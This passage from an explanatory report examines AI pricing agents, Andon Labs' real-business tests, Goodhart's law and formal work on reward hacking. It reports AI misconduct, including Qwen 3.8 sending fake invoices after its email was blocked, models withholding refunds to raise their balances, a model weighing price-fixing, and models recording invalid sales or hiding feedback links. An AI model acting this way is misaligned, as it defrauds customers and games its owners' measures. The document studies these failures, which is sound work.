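| Gemini and GPT | 2.06 | Gemini 52%, GPT 17% |
| Claude and GPT | 1.55 | Claude 25%, GPT −32% |
| DeepSeek and GPT | 1.55 | DeepSeek 26%, GPT −48% |

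Gemini set the highest opening prices and kept the market price up, but it earned less than Claude or DeepSeek whenever it shared a market with one of them. DeepSeek firms charged an average of 1.79 against Gemini's 1.85, and they won a much larger share of sales because of that six-cent difference. Gemini seldom responded, so the advantage lasted. Lee points out that a regulator looking for the firm that led prices up would find one that gained comparatively little.

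In the market with one firm per model, the average fell to 2 per cent of the extra profit. Lee says the models ranked the same there as in the pairs, but Claude, at 16 per cent, was slightly ahead of DeepSeek, at 12. Mixing models did not reliably lower profits. The average was 31 per cent across all the mixed markets and 40 per cent in the uniform ones, but chance could easily explain the difference. Lee used one prompt and only the cheapest models, with almost no reasoning, so the ranking is weak evidence about the larger models that Andon Labs tested.

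### Real customers

Andon Labs opened 15 real businesses on 30 November 2026 in a test called *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench). Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each ran five, with $1,000 per business. The models had to think of something to sell, build a website and find customers. After 77 hours, all 15 businesses had lost money, $2,742 in total. That total excludes the cost of running the models, according to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026).

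Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales, mostly permit reports for builders and same-day funeral programmes, but it spent heavily on advertising and lost an average of $203 per business. Gemini 4 Neon made the other sale and lost $256 per business. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing, lost $89 per business and came first.

A model that spent nothing would have beaten all of them on profit. Profit over 77 hours has the same flaw as the one-week detergent test in the discussion of price experiments, because advertising costs count at once and any repeat customers come later. Astra concluded that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) reports that Andon Labs attributed this more to pessimism than to data, so Astra may have judged poorly and still reached a conclusion that suited the measure.

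The gap between these losses and the $9,628 that Fable 5.2 had after its simulated year does not show how much the simulation exaggerates, because the two tests differ in too many ways. A vending machine comes with a location, passers-by and familiar products, whereas the real businesses had to create their own demand. The real test lasted less than 1 per cent of a year and covered the start-up period, when a new business has most of its set-up costs and fewest customers. It also required easy refunds and banned unsolicited sales messages, which ruled out some tactics that made money in the simulation. A fair comparison would need the same kind of business, run for the same length of time, in both settings.

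Misconduct did occur in a test with fewer restrictions. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a test in which seven models were each given $300 and a computer and told to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. After email providers blocked one of them, Qwen 3.8, for sending too many messages, it sent strangers invoices totalling $12,431 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices immediately, and the seven models earned nothing. The behaviour is therefore not confined to simulations, although a simulation may leave out obstacles such as blocked email accounts.

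### Prices tuned on synthetic shoppers

Vending-Bench 2 simulates its customers with a formula, and 新智元 reports that Fable 5.2 recognised it. The model recalled from the benchmark's paper that each product has a price sensitivity, a reference price and a base level of sales. A seller who knew this could calculate the best price under the formula without learning anything about people who buy drinks. Fable 5.2 does not seem to have benefited from this knowledge. It suspected that suppliers and customers were traps, placed only small orders and paid 40 per cent more than necessary for the same goods. Andon Labs says caution only partly explains its low score.

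Companies can also use a language model to simulate customers. They describe a shopper to it, ask what that shopper would buy or pay, and repeat this for thousands of invented shoppers. The answers may differ from what real people would buy or pay.

An invented example shows how such an error could affect a price. Suppose a chocolate bar costs 50 cents to supply, and real shoppers' willingness to pay (the most they would give for it) is spread evenly between nothing and $5. Of every 100 shoppers, 100 − 20p buy at a price of p dollars. The most profitable price is $2.75, at which 45 of them buy and the shop makes a profit of $101.25.

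Suppose that the synthetic shoppers would each pay 86 per cent more than the real ones, so their values are spread evenly up to $9.30. The best price for them is $4.90. At that price the simulation predicts 47 sales and a profit of about $208, but only 2 of the 100 real shoppers buy, and the shop earns $8.80.

Surveying more synthetic shoppers would not help, just as more records did not help the busy-day shop. If every valuation were 86 per cent too high, the shop could divide by 1.86, but it would have no reason to expect the same correction to work for coffee or washing powder.

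The error need not be uniform either. Suppose the model playing the shoppers accepts any price that ends in 99, or treats the first price mentioned in the question as normal. Software that tries thousands of prices and product descriptions will tend to find such a pattern and base its recommendation on it, because the synthetic shoppers are an exploitable model of the market, like those in the mathematical analysis. If human shoppers don't behave the same way, the extra profit will exist only in the simulation.

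In the chocolate example, a small trial with people would reveal the problem. If the shop offered the bar to 100 real customers at $4.90, about 2 would buy it, compared with the predicted 47.

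## Proxy objectives that look right in typical cases

Suppose a shop buys a product for $4 and sells 10 − p units a week at a price of p dollars. The owner wants profit, but the pricing software maximises revenue.

| Price | Units sold | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 6 | $24 | $0 |
| $5 | 5 | $25 | $5 |
| $6 | 4 | $24 | $8 |
| $7 | 3 | $21 | $9 |
| $8 | 2 | $16 | $8 |
| $9 | 1 | $9 | $5 |

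Between $4 and $5, revenue and profit rise together. A retailer that has only charged prices in this range will find that its best weeks for revenue were also its best weeks for profit, so revenue looks like a safe proxy objective. But revenue peaks at a price of $5, and profit peaks at $7. Software that maximizes revenue will therefore settle on $5, where the retailer makes a profit of $5 a week instead of the $9 it could make at $7.

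Unlike the toy shop that settled at $6.67, this retailer may have a perfect estimate of demand. Its software finds the price that best meets the objective it was given.

### Four versions of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimisation can break the link between a proxy and a goal, each of which has a counterpart in pricing.

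In the regressional version, the proxy equals the goal plus random error, so the option with the highest score tends to have an error that raised its score. This is the optimiser's curse, which made the best-looking of ten equally good prices fall short of its estimate. Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable with any inexact measure.

In the extremal version, the search for a high score leads to conditions unlike those in which the proxy and the goal were correlated. The decision tree that predicted 70 sales at $50 had seen only prices of $10 and $12, where its simple rule worked. A correct rule can also fail past a point where the market changes, such as a price above which buyers have to pay import duty.

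The causal version occurs when someone acts on the proxy instead of observing it. The toy hotel's high rates were a sign of a busy town, but raising the rate on a quiet night does not make the town busier. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this intervention to a teacher who changes students' grades without teaching them anything.

In the adversarial version, someone with different aims breaks the link. A shop that copies Amazon's prices is using them as a proxy for the competitive price, and the FTC alleges that Project Nessie exploited such copying. The incentives an owner sets can also cause the problem. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a British reward for dead ones. The language models that withheld refunds to increase their bank balance fit this pattern.

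These failures need different remedies. Random price tests would correct the hotel's estimate, but they would not stop a competitor from exploiting a shop that copies its prices. A price cap would prevent the decision tree from choosing $50, but it would not correct the hotel's estimate.

### When revenue and profit disagree

Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if there are two policies, A and B, where A scores higher on the proxy but B scores higher on the true objective. If the shop must choose one price from $4, $4.50 and $5 and keep to it, revenue is an unhackable proxy for profit, because both rank the three prices in the same order. Adding $7 to the list makes revenue hackable, since $7 brings in less revenue than $5 but more profit.

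Revenue and profit can rank pricing policies differently even on the short list if the shop can vary its price at random. Always charging $4.50 brings in $24.75 a week in revenue and $2.75 in profit. Charging $5 in 60 per cent of weeks and $4 in the rest lowers average weekly revenue to $24.60 but raises average profit to $3.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If a system can choose any policy, including random mixtures, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true objective does, or if either the proxy or the true objective gives every policy the same score.

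This standard is strict, and a proxy can be hackable without doing harm. Software that maximises revenue on the short list will choose $5, which is also the most profitable of the three prices. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition may be too strict. It treats missing a profitable policy as seriously as finding a harmful one.

### Proxies that track the goal under ordinary prices

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a definition of reward hacking that is closer to how people choose proxies in practice. A designer usually has some ordinary behaviour in mind, called the base policy, and picks a measure that correlates with the goal under that behaviour. The definition therefore requires a positive correlation, r, between the proxy and the true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when optimising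 such a proxy leaves the true reward lower than under the base policy.

By this definition, the retailer that has charged $4 to $5 does not suffer from reward hacking, because at $5 it still earns at least as much as before, even though it misses the best price. Reward hacking does occur at a retailer that has charged $7, $8 and $9 equally often. Revenue and profit have a correlation of 0.98 at those three prices, but software that maximises revenue will cut the price to $5, which lowers profit from an average of $7.33 to $5.

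Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much the true reward changes when behaviour changes. Let ΔR be the change in the average true reward and ΔP the change in the average proxy, and let σ_R and σ_P be their standard deviations under the base policy. Then

ΔR/σ_R ≥ (1/r) × [ΔP/σ_P − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

The term χ² measures how far the new behaviour departs from the old. It equals the average ratio of each action's new frequency to its old one, weighted by the new frequencies, minus 1. If the second retailer always charges $7, which it used to charge a third of the time, χ² is 3 − 1 = 2. The formula then guarantees that profit rises by at least $1.54 a week, and the actual increase is $1.67. The retailer has never charged $5, so χ² is infinite for that price and the formula guarantees nothing.

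The formula suggests maximising the proxy minus a penalty for unusual behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues tried this in a traffic simulator where self-driving cars shared the road with human drivers. Without the penalty, cars rewarded for average speed learned to block the slip roads, which kept the motorway moving but trapped the cars queuing behind. Total commuting time was about 25 times that of a base policy modelled on human driving. With the penalty, it was about half that of the base policy.

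The penalty works best when it covers the situations a system gets into as well as its individual decisions. In a simulator of diabetes patients, a policy that tended to give slightly less insulin than usual led to blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Similarly, a shop could offer discounts slightly more often each month until its customers stopped paying full price.

To estimate r, a shop would need to measure profit under its ordinary prices. Laidlaw and colleagues report results for the penalty strength that gave the best true reward. A real user may be unable to observe that reward, but the χ² penalty did well over a fairly wide range of strengths. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* adds that the method optimises one fixed proxy and offers no strong guarantee for other proxies that correlate with the goal. A penalty for unusual prices also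 wouldn't help the retailer at $5, which has to try prices outside its usual range to discover that $7 is better.

### What the proxy leaves out

A proxy may omit something the owner values. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a world with several attributes, where the owner wants more of each. Resources are limited, so at some point more of one attribute means less of another. They prove that if a system maximises a proxy that includes only some of the attributes and eventually settles down, all the others end up at their lowest possible values. This is because, as long as any of an omitted attribute is left, the system can give some up to get more of an included one.

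Software that controls only the price has few ways to make such trades. In the revenue example, the proxy leaves out costs, but a price below $5 would increase costs and reduce revenue, so maximizing revenue would not lead the software to go lower. If it also controlled the advertising budget, it would keep spending as long as another dollar of advertising brought in even a cent of revenue.

Driving an omitted attribute to its minimum leaves the owner worse off only in some cases. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell identify a mathematical condition, compactness, under which it can. Roughly, compactness means that, whatever level of value we choose, no attribute can rise or fall without limit among the outcomes that resources allow and that the owner values at least that much. Under this condition, maximising any incomplete proxy can make the owner as badly off as you like, provided that an omitted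 attribute can fall far enough.

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong. Neth's example uses happiness and beauty, but it applies equally well to a shop's sales, x, and its customers' goodwill, y. The owner values x + y, limited resources keep 2^x + 2^y at or below 20, and neither x nor y can fall below zero. Software that maximises sales alone leaves the shop with about 4.25 units of sales and no goodwill. The shop's total therefore falls from 6 to about 4.25 if it began with 3 units of each, but rises slightly from 4 if it began with 2 of each.

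Compactness holds for both shops, so it does not show which one the proxy will harm. It also excludes owners for whom things can only get so bad, although a poor proxy can harm them too.

Neth proposes two other conditions. Under Minimal Balance, the best possible outcome always includes more than the minimum of some omitted attribute, so maximising the proxy cannot reach it. Under Actual Balance, some omitted attribute is above its minimum, and reducing it to the minimum would make things worse than they are today, whatever else improved. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves things worse than doing nothing would. Both shops meet the first condition, but only the one that began with 3 of each meets the second. A real owner could apply the second condition by asking whether any increase in sales would make up for losing all the shop's goodwill.

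Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the owner can do better by changing the proxy as circumstances change. Their method keeps shifting resources from the attribute that currently matters least to the one that matters most. Neth objects that the method requires measuring every attribute, and that people often use proxies because they can't.

Neth suggests stopping when things start to get worse and then looking for a better proxy. This is more practical, but a shop may not notice in time. The detergent sale looked profitable in its first week, before households had used up their stocks. Even when profit falls, the cause may be a competitor's sale rather than the shop's software.

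### Treating a means as an end

A proxy can include the right goal and still fail badly if it also rewards a step towards that goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) demonstrates this in an example with only three situations.

The company deals with one customer at a time and waits 15 days on average for the next one. It then gives the customer a free trial, which costs $1 a day in support. If it asks for payment after one day, it earns $20 the next day and goes back to waiting. It can also extend the trial for as long as it likes. Asking for payment after one day earns $19 every 17 days on average, or about $1.12 a day.

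Suppose the designers of the company's pricing system want to encourage trials, so they score each trial day as a gain of $1.50 instead of a loss of $1. Under this scoring, completing the sale scores $21.50 every 17 days, or about $1.26 a day, but extending the trial forever scores $1.50 a day. The system therefore never requests payment, and the company loses $1 a day. A sale still scores more than 13 times as much as a trial day, but the system can collect the smaller reward every day.

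Marklund and colleagues prove a more general result for the three situations. Suppose a proxy mixes the true reward with the later benefit expected from each situation. Maximising this proxy leads to the worst possible outcome, however small the share of expected benefit, if the final reward is large enough and the wait for another chance is long enough. The theorem covers only their example, though they expect similar trouble wherever a system can rarely return to the goal but can easily repeat a step towards it.

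The boat in CoastRunners had a similar opportunity, because its designers intended the targets it kept hitting as steps towards finishing the race.

This kind of mistake can happen even if nobody deliberately adds a bonus. Some systems learn what to reward from people's choices, and people often choose something because of what it leads to. A manager may run a loss-making launch offer to win regular customers. A system that learns from this choice could treat launch offers as valuable in themselves and keep running them. Marklund and colleagues prove that a common learning method can make this error, under simplified assumptions about how people choose.

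### Specification gaming or estimation error?

Whether a pricing failure counts as specification gaming depends partly on what the specification includes. Krakovna and colleagues include the training environment. In a discussion of their post, they add that even a reward that captured the task perfectly would need correct assumptions about the environment. On this view, a hotel that trains its software on confounded records has specified the task badly, and the software has learned the patterns in those records.

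The opposing view is that this is ordinary estimation error, because the hotel's software has a biased estimate of the effect of price and has not followed an instruction too literally or found a loophole. One common usage of *reward hacking*, a closely related term, is similarly restricted. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a definition that covers undesired behaviour only if it earns a high reward under the function used in training.

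*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes specification problems from robustness problems. Its test environments include a hidden score for the behaviour the designers wanted. The problem is one of specification if the system's reward differs from this score, and one of robustness if the two agree but the system still behaves badly.

In the busy-day shop, revenue was a reasonable objective, and charging $12 every day reduced it. The system failed by its own measure, so this is a robustness problem, and "estimation error" describes it well. The broad definition of specification gaming can still include it, because the training rewarded a good fit to the records and the wrong rule fitted them. But by that definition, every biased regression would count as specification gaming. Using the term here could also lead an engineer to rewrite a sound objective instead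 of running the random price tests the shop needs.

The one-week detergent test is harder to classify. The sale did raise that week's profit. If the shop set its software to maximise weekly profit, the software did so at the owner's expense, which is specification gaming even without a clever trick. But if the shop set it to maximise lasting profit and the software used one week's results to predict that, the sale is an estimation error. The price alone doesn't show which objective the shop set.

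In the clearest case of gaming, models withheld refunds that Vending-Bench 2 did not enforce, which increased the balance named in their instructions. They made no estimation error, because the simulation let them keep the money. It would be an error to assume, when running a real shop, that unpaid refunds would never cost them money.

### Do better optimisers help or harm?

A better optimiser gets closer to the maximum of the proxy, which may or may not help the owner. Suppose a retailer starts at a price of $9 and cuts it a dollar at a time for as long as revenue rises. Profit rises from $5 to $9, then falls back to $5 by the time revenue peaks. Software that got stuck at a price of $7 would earn this retailer more. But a retailer that starts at a price of $4 benefits from a better optimiser until the price reaches $5. Skalse and colleagues note that in some reinforcement learning experiments,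 true reward also rose and then suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept improving.

More capable language models may also find more ways to raise a score. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models in eight settings where an unintended action earns a high score. In one, a model working in sales can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale, such as one with too large a discount. In another, a customer-service model can avoid bad ratings by withholding the feedback link from angry customers.

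The study compared four open models before and after reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to reward models for solving problems, including maths and coding problems, by working through them in writing. The rate of specification gaming rose in all four models, with relative increases of 32 to 170 per cent. At those increases, a rate of 10 per cent would become roughly 13 to 27 per cent. The smallest rise was in the model that had already learned from other models' written reasoning.

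Averaged across models, the rate rose by 43 per cent in the non-coding settings and 301 per cent in the coding ones. Part of the increase may reflect ability more than willingness, because before the training some models could not get far enough in the harder tasks to exploit them. The researchers also could not tell whether the training had rewarded similar exploits or whether the models' new style of reasoning was responsible. None of the settings involved choosing prices, and all the models are older than those in Andon Labs' recent tests.

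Greater capability could also prevent some pricing errors. A line fitted to hotel records uses only rates and bookings. A language model that knows how hotels work could identify busy periods as a possible explanation for both, ask for a calendar of local events, or propose a random price test. This is plausible, but Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues did not test it. However, even a perfect reasoner could not choose between Alice's and Bob's models of hoodie demand from the sales records alone.

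A more capable model may also understand better what its owner wants. More reasoning might make a model reconsider gaming a task on impulse, or help it succeed if it is gaming the task deliberately. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found some evidence for both. All six models they tested at different levels of reasoning effort gamed more often at high effort than at low, though for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Yet every model had at least one setting where more effort reduced gaming. In the sales task, two Claude models gamed less often with more reasoning, while OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did so more often. A model may also understand its owner's wishes without acting on them. Fable 5 described price-fixing as unethical but later considered it.

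The study tested two simple remedies. The first was to tell models what to do if a task was impossible, such as skipping it. In a data-entry test where one article was missing, this reduced the share of runs with an invented summary to below 3 per cent for every model except Grok, for which it was still 7 per cent. Across all three settings with impossible tasks, gaming fell sharply for the OpenAI and xAI models but stayed the same or rose slightly for the others.

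The second remedy was an instruction not to use the exploit available in each setting. This reduced gaming in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had rarely gamed the tasks without it. It almost eliminated invalid sales but had less effect on gaming in the coding tasks. The instructions named the exact exploit, so they probably worked better than a real shop's instructions would. An owner might think to forbid invalid sales but might not think to tell the model to report a duplicate shipment.
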